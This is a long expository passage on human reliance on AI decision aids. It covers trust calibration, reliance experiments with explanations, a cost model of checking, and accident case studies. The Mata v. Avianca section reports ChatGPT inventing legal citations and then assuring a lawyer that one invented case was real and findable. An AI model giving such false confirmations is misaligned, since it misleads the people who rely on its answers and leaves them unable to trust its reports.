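Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think that researchers have stretched the idea of trust calibration too far. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. A decision aid recommends the left path because, as it correctly states, that path is shorter. The hiker takes it, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the aid was well placed, but we can infer little from that about whether the decision was good.

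Their argument depends on a distinction from decision theory. In a "small-world" problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, even if some of the probabilities are not. In a "large-world" problem, people may not know all the options or outcomes, or even be sure what they want. Calibration makes sense in small-world problems because the system can be judged against a correct answer, which a large-world problem may not have. The system can also change the user's goals, and with them the standard for judging it. A study that records only whether people accept or reject a recommendation cannot show whether they were considering the right question.

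Choosing a diversion airport is partly a large-world problem. A crew has to pick an airport, decide how to choose it (follow the aid, ask the controller or apply a company rule) and decide what matters most, such as a nearby hospital or an easy onward journey. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help with all three decisions. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. They also accept that judging a decision by its process is hard, since most people would refuse to call the hiker's choice a success.

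Defenders of calibration can reply that the hiker did misplace some trust, because the aid was meant to find the shortest path and the hiker relied on it for a safe one. Lee and See include purpose among the bases of trust, and by their account a person should trust a system only for what it can do. Defenders can also divide a large problem into smaller ones. No one can say for certain which airport was best, but the crew can compare the fuel left on landing with the gauge reading. Without a standard like this, it is hard to tell whether any kind of assistance has improved decisions.

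These replies work if the operator knows what she wants from the system. They are weaker if the system changes how she sees the problem, as early recommendations did in the study of dispatchers and pilots. A crew could rely on every figure in the aid's table to the right degree and still never think of traffic. An airline testing such an aid would therefore need to measure reliance on the outputs it can check, and separately record whether crews asked the controller about Hanover before committing to it.

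## What explanations do to reliance: the experiments

In the invented example of the 100 patients, an explanation made nurses follow both right and wrong advice more often. Several experiments have found the same pattern in real people, but in others an explanation helped people reject wrong advice. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the explanation makes the answer easy to check.

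### Following right and wrong advice alike

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had improved people's decisions in earlier studies, on tasks from medicine to trivia, but that in nearly all of these studies the AI would have done better alone. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. In such a task, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at recognising its mistakes.

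Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, and the rest answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words in the reviews, and for the logic questions it was a short argument prepared by one of the researchers. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every answer whether they had been right.

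Seeing the AI's answer and confidence score made people more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone. On the beer reviews, accuracy rose from 82 to 89 per cent. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy further on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better when that answer was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

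The confidence scores may have left little for an explanation to add. The AI got eight of the 50 reviews in each set wrong, and seven of those eight were among the 25 it was least confident about. Bansal and colleagues also tried an explanation that highlighted evidence against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate overall.

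Accuracy did not improve significantly even when a researcher picked the highlighted phrases by hand. Yet on the beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw these phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only a confidence score.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw the reasons for its answer did 5 per cent better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

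Explanations can also affect people who adjust a system's figure instead of accepting or rejecting it. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants and a system's rating of how suitable each one was. Three ratings were accurate and three were 40 per cent too low. Participants moved further from the inaccurate ratings than from the accurate ones, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong. But those who received explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than those who did not, even though the CVs contained the evidence against those ratings. With accurate ratings, the explanations made little difference.

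### Clinicians and a biased model

Medical training does not reliably protect people from bad advice that comes with an explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to estimate how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps of the chest X-rays.

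| AI support | Change from the accuracy of 73 per cent without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased models. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the improvement could be due to chance, though a moderate benefit remains possible. The maps for the biased models marked irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which an alert reader could have taken as a warning. But two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased in this way, so they had little reason to look for it.

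Biased predictions lowered accuracy much more than good ones raised it. On these averages, a hospital that used the model without heat maps would lose accuracy overall if more than about one prediction in five were biased, since 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) is 20 per cent. With heat maps, the break-even point would be about one in three.

### How one explanation can pull both ways

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for the psychological causes of such results. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. Of the participants, 102 also saw a chart of Shapley values, which showed how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The original model was about 98 per cent accurate, so the researchers altered its input data until it was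 wrong on half the cars. Participants received no feedback.

The AI was right 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers, but nobody had told people this. Of the twelve cars, people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one on an average of 1, and corrected a wrong answer on an average of 0.6. Consulting the AI therefore made them slightly less accurate.

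Matschak and colleagues then used questionnaires to estimate how perceived transparency, the feeling of understanding the AI's reasoning, affected the number of right answers people gave up. They found three routes:

| Route | Estimated effect on giving up right answers |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through more trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through assigning more responsibility to the AI | +0.217 |
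| Total | +0.173 |

On this account, people who find an AI transparent resist its mistakes better as long as their trust and sense of responsibility stay the same. But transparency also makes the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and these effects outweigh the benefit. Perceived transparency had no clear direct effect on how often people corrected their own wrong answers.

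The study offers a plausible account of how explanations mislead people, but it does not establish that these explanations did. The researchers controlled who saw explanations, but they only measured how transparent the AI seemed to each person. Someone who already admires AI may find it both competent and easy to understand, which could produce the same correlations. The correlation between seeing the charts and giving up right answers was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200 people (p is roughly 0.14).

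### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, chose a task in which checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw an explanation, such as a marked path that they could follow by eye to see whether it ran into a wall.

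In easy mazes, explaining the answer with a marked path did not reduce over-reliance, because people could find the exit about as quickly without it. In hard mazes, people who saw the marked path accepted fewer wrong answers. The benefit shrank or disappeared when the explanation was hard to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make, and that many earlier explanations made no difference because they did not make the answers easier to check.

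Trivia players can check an explanation against the clues in the question. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents built by other people. Each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AIs, each with a confidence score and a written explanation. The researchers recorded 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer. The teams' first answers were right 43 per cent of the time and their final answers 82 per cent.

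When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often. In one case, a team had advice from two AIs. One agreed with the team's answer at 95 per cent confidence, and the other gave a different answer at 80 per cent. The team read both explanations, preferred the second because it cited the wording of the question, and switched to the right answer.

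The link may not be causal, because nobody assigned the explanations at random. Agents that cite clues may also give better answers, or may cite clues mainly when a question is easy. Explanations also had little influence in the tournaments. When teams revised an answer, they usually relied on the two AIs' agreement (55 per cent of decisions) or their own knowledge (35 per cent), and on an explanation in only about 4 per cent.

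Players also preferred some explanations for poor reasons. Gor and colleagues compared the features that predicted whether an answer was right with those that predicted whether people chose it. Correct answers tended to come with reasoning that a language model rated as coherent and as showing a grasp of the question. People preferred explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question in wording. Only the use of evidence was among the six strongest predictors of both correctness and choice. A quotation can therefore help players who check it, but it can also mislead players who are merely impressed by it.

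Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested similar features in a controlled experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The 308 participants answered factual questions with the help of a language model. They relied more on the model's answers when these included supporting details, whether the answers were right or wrong. But they relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or had supporting details that were inconsistent with each other.

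The last result creates a problem for designers, because a supplier that edits contradictions out of an explanation will make it read better but may also remove a sign that the answer is unreliable.

### Verifiability and the cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that the results vary so much because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. It also argues that for most tasks, no explanation can do this. A path through a maze lets a person check the suggested exit, but a heat map on an X-ray shows only where the model responded, so the doctor still has to make the diagnosis.

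For the logic questions used by Bansal and colleagues, one of the researchers wrote a plausible explanation for every answer option, right or wrong, so a plausible explanation was no evidence that the AI had chosen the right one. To check the answer, participants had to solve the question themselves, which they could have done without the explanation.

An explanation can expose some mistakes, such as bad input data, even in tasks where nobody can confirm the answer. Suppose a sepsis alert lists a temperature of 41 degrees as its main reason, but the nurse has just measured 37. She can reject that reason at once, even though a correct temperature would not have proved that the patient had sepsis.

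Even when a check is possible, an operator has to decide whether it is worth the effort. A simple model of that decision says to check if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, *L* is the loss if the mistake goes through, and *c* is the time and effort of checking, in the same units as the loss. Suppose *p* is 0.02, *d* is 0.8 and *L* is 100. The expected benefit of a check is 1.6, so the operator should skip the check if *c* is 2 and make it if *c* is 1.

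An explanation can change any of these quantities, or the operator's beliefs about them:

| Situation | Expected benefit | Cost | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 | 2 | No |
| Explanation halves the cost of checking | 1.6 | 1 | Yes |
| It also makes the AI seem half as likely to be wrong | 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8 | 1 | No |
| It halves the cost, but the operator feels responsible for only half of the loss | 0.02 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.8 | 1 | No |
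| No explanation, but a low confidence score puts the chance of error at 10 per cent | 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 | 2 | Yes |

The second row corresponds to the marked path in a hard maze. The third and fourth correspond to the trust and responsibility routes that Matschak and colleagues describe. In both, the explanation makes checking easier, but the operator still stops checking. The last row shows why a good confidence score can help more than an explanation. The score raises the expected benefit of checking only for doubtful cases, so the operator knows which ones to check.

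The model also predicts that people will check less as systems improve. If the effort of a check is set at 1, checking stops being worthwhile once the AI is wrong in fewer than one case in 80, because 1 / (0.8 × 100) is 0.0125. An operator who then stops checking is making a reasonable choice, but every remaining mistake will go through. A deployer that wants those mistakes caught has to make checking easier or find someone else to do it.

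Checking can also do harm if it leads the operator to reject correct advice. Suppose this happens in one in ten of the cases where the AI is right, with a loss of 10 each time. The expected harm is 0.98 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.98, which reduces the net benefit of a check from 1.6 to 0.62, so even the check that costs 1 is no longer worth making.

Few operators calculate anything like this, and an operator who gets no feedback can't estimate *p* reliably. The person who makes the effort to check also rarely bears the loss. A nurse near the end of a shift may give more weight to the effort of a five-minute check than to a 2 per cent chance of harm to a patient, so an organisation cannot assume that her decisions about what to check will be the best ones for the patient.

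### Experts who reject correct advice

Most of these experiments look for over-reliance, but experts often rely on AI too little. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, describes four medical studies. In one, 12 Italian radiologists each examined 120 knee scans for lesions. They made a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnoses were right on 79 per cent of the scans, and the AI was right on 80 per cent.

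When a radiologist was initially wrong and the AI was right, the radiologist usually refused to switch. Campagner and colleagues report an odds ratio of 6.94, meaning the radiologists rejected such advice roughly seven times as often as they accepted it. They seldom gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Their accuracy rose only slightly, to about 80 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on about 96 per cent of the scans.

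This looks like plain stubbornness, but the radiologists had little to gain by being more obliging. On the same assumption, the AI was right in only about 52 per cent of the cases where the two disagreed:

(0.80 × 0.21) / (0.80 × 0.21 + 0.20 × 0.79) ≈ 0.52

A radiologist who always deferred to the AI when they disagreed would have done no better than one who never did. The radiologists lacked a way to tell which disagreements to take seriously. For half of the scans, the AI's diagnosis came with a heat map, but there is no sign that this helped. If anything, radiologists rejected correct advice more often with the maps than without them, although the difference could be due to chance and the two halves contained different scans.

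Campagner and colleagues report a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions across their four studies, though the groups they describe add up to 314 people. Only two of the studies compared advice with and without explanations, one with 12 radiologists and the other with 21 participants who classified heartbeat recordings. The largest study, in which 274 participants watched endoscopy videos, did not make this comparison, and neither did a study of seven orthopaedists reading X-rays.

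The heartbeat study found that novices were influenced more by advice alone than by advice with an explanation. They changed their minds in about a quarter of cases when shown only the AI's diagnosis. However, the explanation always came after the diagnosis, when the most easily persuaded novices had already switched. A cardiologist had also deliberately written 40 per cent of the explanations to be wrong or irrelevant. Some of the published confidence intervals are implausibly narrow. One puts a group of radiologists' agreement with the AI at between 73 and 74 per cent, but even data from all 12 radiologists, with 60 scans each, would give a margin of about three points either way.

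The trivia players also rejected correct advice, especially when one of the two AIs agreed with their wrong answer. If the other AI then gave the right answer, the team failed to adopt it 64.5 per cent of the time. Gor and colleagues think strong teams were particularly prone to this because they were too sure of their first answer, although they also report that skilled players were better calibrated overall. An explanation from the dissenting AI has to overcome both the team's own belief and the other AI's support for it.

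### What the pooled studies show

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with an AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Giving people explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference to the result.

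We would expect an average near zero if some explanations help and others mislead. The average also compares experiments that differ in many other ways, such as the task and the participants, so a real effect could be hard to detect. Comparing people within the same experiment avoids much of this problem. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) did this in a smaller meta-analysis of explainable AI and found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions compared with showing the AI's prediction alone.

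A newer meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), covers 90 studies and finds a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, but this does not show that people made better decisions.

Little of the evidence from medical imaging is strong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the heat map added, but the second gain was not statistically significant. Another of the eight measured how much 118 people understood, trusted and liked three kinds of explanation, but the participants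 were not medical experts.

### Can explanations calibrate trust?

Afroogh and colleagues think researchers should stop trying to calibrate users' trust with post-hoc explanations of opaque models. They want experts to certify a system's outputs. If their position is read as a general claim that explanations cannot calibrate trust, it conflicts with the maze experiments, where an explanation led people to accept fewer wrong answers. It also conflicts with the effect of sources on readers of a language model's answers.

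Afroogh and colleagues could reply that these were not explanations of a model. The maze AI was simulated, so the marked path could not describe how a real model had found the exit. The path and the sources gave people evidence about the answer, regardless of how it was produced. This reply would narrow their claim but keep it tenable, and make it more useful to designers. The narrower claim implies that operators often need to know what would show an answer to be wrong more than they need an account of the model's computation.

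Heat maps and lists of influential features brought no significant gain over the AI's answer, shown with or without a confidence score, for Bansal's reviewers, Jabbour's clinicians or the neurosurgeons. But a lack of significant results does not prove that such explanations can never work, and the study of clinicians could not rule out a gain of seven points with the biased model. The book-review results also suggest that people can resist a persuasive explanation when they are good at the task and soon find out about the AI's mistakes.

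Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 explainable systems, which found that the most helpful features let users interact with the system and adapt it. Designers used these features least. This finding counts against current designs more than against explanation itself.

Certification cannot fully do what an explanation is supposed to do for the operator. Experts can establish that a diversion aid is right in 98 per cent of test cases, but the crew over Hamburg still has to decide whether it is right this time.

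## Accidents and failures in service

People involved in accidents had far more to lose than participants in the reliance experiments, who lost a few cents at most by following bad advice. Investigators can often establish, to a fraction of a second, what the system did and how the operator responded. But they can't rerun an accident with a better explanation from the system, so judging whether one would have helped is partly guesswork.

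Three of the five cases below involve machine learning: a self-driving test car, Tesla's driver assistance and a chatbot. The other two, a flight-control function and a collision-avoidance system, were conventional automation that followed rules written by engineers. The main problem with the Epic sepsis model was weak evidence that it worked, but most of these cases went wrong later, in the interaction between the system and the operator.

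### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tend to push the nose up when the wing meets the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). Boeing added a function called MCAS to counter this. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor measured an angle of attack above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

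On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few of these movements before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

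The Lion Air pilots knew little or nothing about MCAS, according to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*, a summary of the Indonesian investigators' final report. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) lists a lack of information on how to deal with the failure among the causes.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes why Boeing had expected pilots to cope. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it and follow a memorised procedure, which includes setting two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

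Boeing had tested this with pilots in a simulator, but the testers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a false sensor reading. In the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column vibrate to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB's director of aviation safety told reporters, "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator," as quoted by the Daily Herald. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once.

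On the flight before the Lion Air accident, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. That crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, used the cutout switches and flew on with manual trim. A crew could therefore survive by recognising the symptom without knowing its cause, but knowing about MCAS would probably have made the symptom easier to recognise amid the other alerts.

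The second crash shows the limits of such knowledge. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US aviation regulator had ordered a flight manual addition describing the symptoms and instructing pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling to hold it level. According to the flight recorder, the electric trim was working again about 32 seconds before impact, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

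A change to the design would have been more dependable than an explanation or a procedure. AVweb's *Lion Air* notes that MCAS relied on a single sensor. A version that compared the two sensors could have detected the disagreement on both flights and stayed off. For failures that still reach the crew, the NTSB recommended tools that identify the most urgent action when several alerts sound together.

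### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact.

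| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts that the object will stay still or keep to the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent; holds back braking for one second without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
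| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Begins to steer |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The NTSB notes that developers of such systems rely on machine learning and should expect errors of this kind. The one-second pause was a rule that Uber's engineers had added because they worried that false alarms could cause violent braking.

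The operator had completed three weeks of training and had ridden this route 73 times with the system in control. She was streaming a television show and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that develops when a system seldom fails. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier and rarely reviewed the in-car videos of its operators.

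Nobody measured the operator's trust before the crash, so it is an inference that she trusted the car too much. She may have thought it could handle anything, or she may have been bored. In either case, an explanation on a screen would not have helped, because she wasn't looking at it. According to the car's data, the system had detected an object it could not classify. A warning about this could have been useful, but only if it was audible.

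The Volvo had its own collision warning, which Uber had switched off to avoid interference between the two systems' radars. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. With full braking, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at its speed of 44 miles an hour. The operator would therefore have had about 1.4 seconds to react. The NTSB's more cautious estimate implies that she had to brake about two seconds before impact, which would have left her only half a second.

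Volvo's automatic braking did not depend on the operator. In the simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's warning and braking systems active, put a second operator back in the car, and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds.

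### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot uses machine learning to recognise lanes, vehicles and other objects. It steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated whether drivers were supervising it as required. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises the agency's analysis of 956 reported crashes. The agency excluded 489, for reasons such as too little data or the other vehicle being at fault, and sorted the other 467 into three groups. The last column below is an interpretation, not part of NHTSA's findings.

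| Type of crash | Number | Link that probably failed |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 | Trust |
| The car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the steering | 111 | Understanding |
| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 | Information or understanding |

In the second group, drivers may have thought that the car was still steering. A clear signal that it had stopped could have helped them more than any explanation of how Autopilot recognises lanes. In the third group, some drivers were using Autopilot in conditions that Tesla advised against, so they either didn't know about the limit or ignored it.

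NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It attributed the gap to the system's design. Autopilot was easy to switch on and took over much of the driving, which encouraged confidence, but its checks on the driver's attention were weak. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. NHTSA's summary does not compare this count with the distance driven, so it does not give a crash rate.

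In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected vehicles to improve the warnings and reduce confusion about whether the system was on. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8 per cent had received the remedy by January 2026. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes of vehicles that had the remedy. It also reports that in tests with the camera covered, the agency could find no change in when the warnings began.

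Attention has since moved to Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also requires supervision. In March 2026 NHTSA extended an investigation of FSD to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The agency is examining whether the cars recognise when glare or dust reduces visibility and give the driver an appropriate out-of-domain warning.

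On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three other deadly crashes in which federal filings listed one of the two systems as engaged. The published records are redacted, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what went wrong.

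### The collision over Überlingen

Tempe and many of the Autopilot crashes involved people who relied too much on automation. In the mid-air collision near Überlingen in southern Germany, a crew acted against a correct automated instruction. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. TCAS follows fixed rules, and when both aircraft have it, it coordinates the instructions so that one climbs and the other descends.

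A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing descended. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know what TCAS had commanded either crew to do, repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

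According to the German investigators' final report (2004), the international and national regulations, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' procedures on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Even a crew that trusted TCAS as much as the controller would therefore have had a reason to follow the controller when the two conflicted.

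TCAS gave no reasons for its commands. A short one, such as "other aircraft descending", might have settled the crew's argument, because it would have contradicted the controller's plan. But they would have had to take it in at night, within seconds, while still arguing. Pilots can follow a rule they learned in advance without having to interpret an explanation. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

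Under that rule, pilots are not supposed to judge each case for themselves, which is unusual for an advisory system. It makes sense for TCAS because each crew's safety depends on what the other does. The danger in this case came from one crew following TCAS while the other did not. If the Tupolev's crew had ignored the controller and followed TCAS, the two aircraft would have moved apart. They would probably also have moved apart if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level while the Tupolev descended.

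### Invented citations in court

Lawyers usually have far more time than pilots to check what an AI system tells them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. By November 2025 it listed more than 500 decisions from around the world. Many involve people who represented themselves, so the total includes more than lawyers' errors.

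In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline and filed a brief that cited invented decisions. The airline's lawyers replied that they could not find several of them. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. When the court demanded copies, he and a colleague submitted texts that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023, the federal judge in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

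The lawyer told the court that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine and had not realised it could invent cases. He trusted it too much because his mental model of it was wrong. If he thought there was no chance of an invented case, even a two-minute check would have seemed pointless. He did try to check by asking ChatGPT, but its answer was weak evidence because it came from the same source as the error.

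A citation is normally one of the best explanations a system can offer, because the reader can check it. But it doesn't protect a reader who takes its presence as proof and doesn't check. Better information about chatbots is probably not enough either, since the cases continued long after *Mata* made headlines. However, part of the increase must come from wider use, and the database cannot show whether lawyers who use chatbots have become more careful.

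### Which link failed

Accidents seldom have a single cause. The Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash lists nine contributing factors, none of which would have caused the crash alone (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). For each case, the table therefore names the factor that, if changed, would most plausibly have prevented the outcome. Choosing that factor is a matter of judgement.

| Case | Technology | Main failed link | Time to act | Most promising change |
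|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | Conventional | Information, after weak evidence about pilots | Over eight minutes | Comparing both sensors; telling crews about MCAS |
| Ethiopian 302 | Conventional | Action | A few minutes | Comparing both sensors |
| Tempe | Machine learning with fixed braking rules | Trust | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive operator | Automatic braking; a second operator |
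| Autopilot | Machine learning | Trust and understanding | Varied | Stronger checks on attention; a clear signal when steering is off |
| Überlingen | Conventional | Action | 36 seconds | A clear rule on which instruction takes precedence |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Machine learning | Understanding | Weeks | Looking up every case |

The Lion Air crew needed to know that MCAS existed and what it felt like when it went wrong. Some Tesla drivers needed to know whether the car was still steering, and the lawyer needed to know that a chatbot can make things up. People can learn most of this before they use a system. None of these operators mainly lacked an explanation of how the system had computed its output. Having plenty of time also does not guarantee that people will check an output. The lawyer, for example, had weeks to check what the chatbot had written but did not do so.

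### Successful reliance leaves no report

Investigators examine accidents, but hardly anyone examines the far more common occasions when an operator relied on a system and no accident followed. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If operators were badly distracted on one in five of those trips, that would be 10,000 trips, only one of which led to an investigation. About 23 minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, and probably no one would have watched the video of that moment if the crash had not happened.

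Errors that people catch are also missing from these records. If a lawyer looks up a citation, finds that it doesn't exist and deletes it, the case never enters Charlotin's database. If a warning makes a driver brake in time, there is no crash for NHTSA to count. Like the hospital incident records discussed earlier, accident reports are a poor guide to how often a system fails, and they can't show how many accidents a warning or an explanation has prevented. The same problem will arise when people approve the actions of AI agents, since most of those approvals will also pass without incident.

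Knowing the outcome can also distort an investigator's judgement. The unstable classifications in Tempe look like an obvious warning once an investigator knows that a woman died, but the system may have produced similar classifications on many uneventful trips. If each had triggered an alarm, operators might have learned to ignore it.

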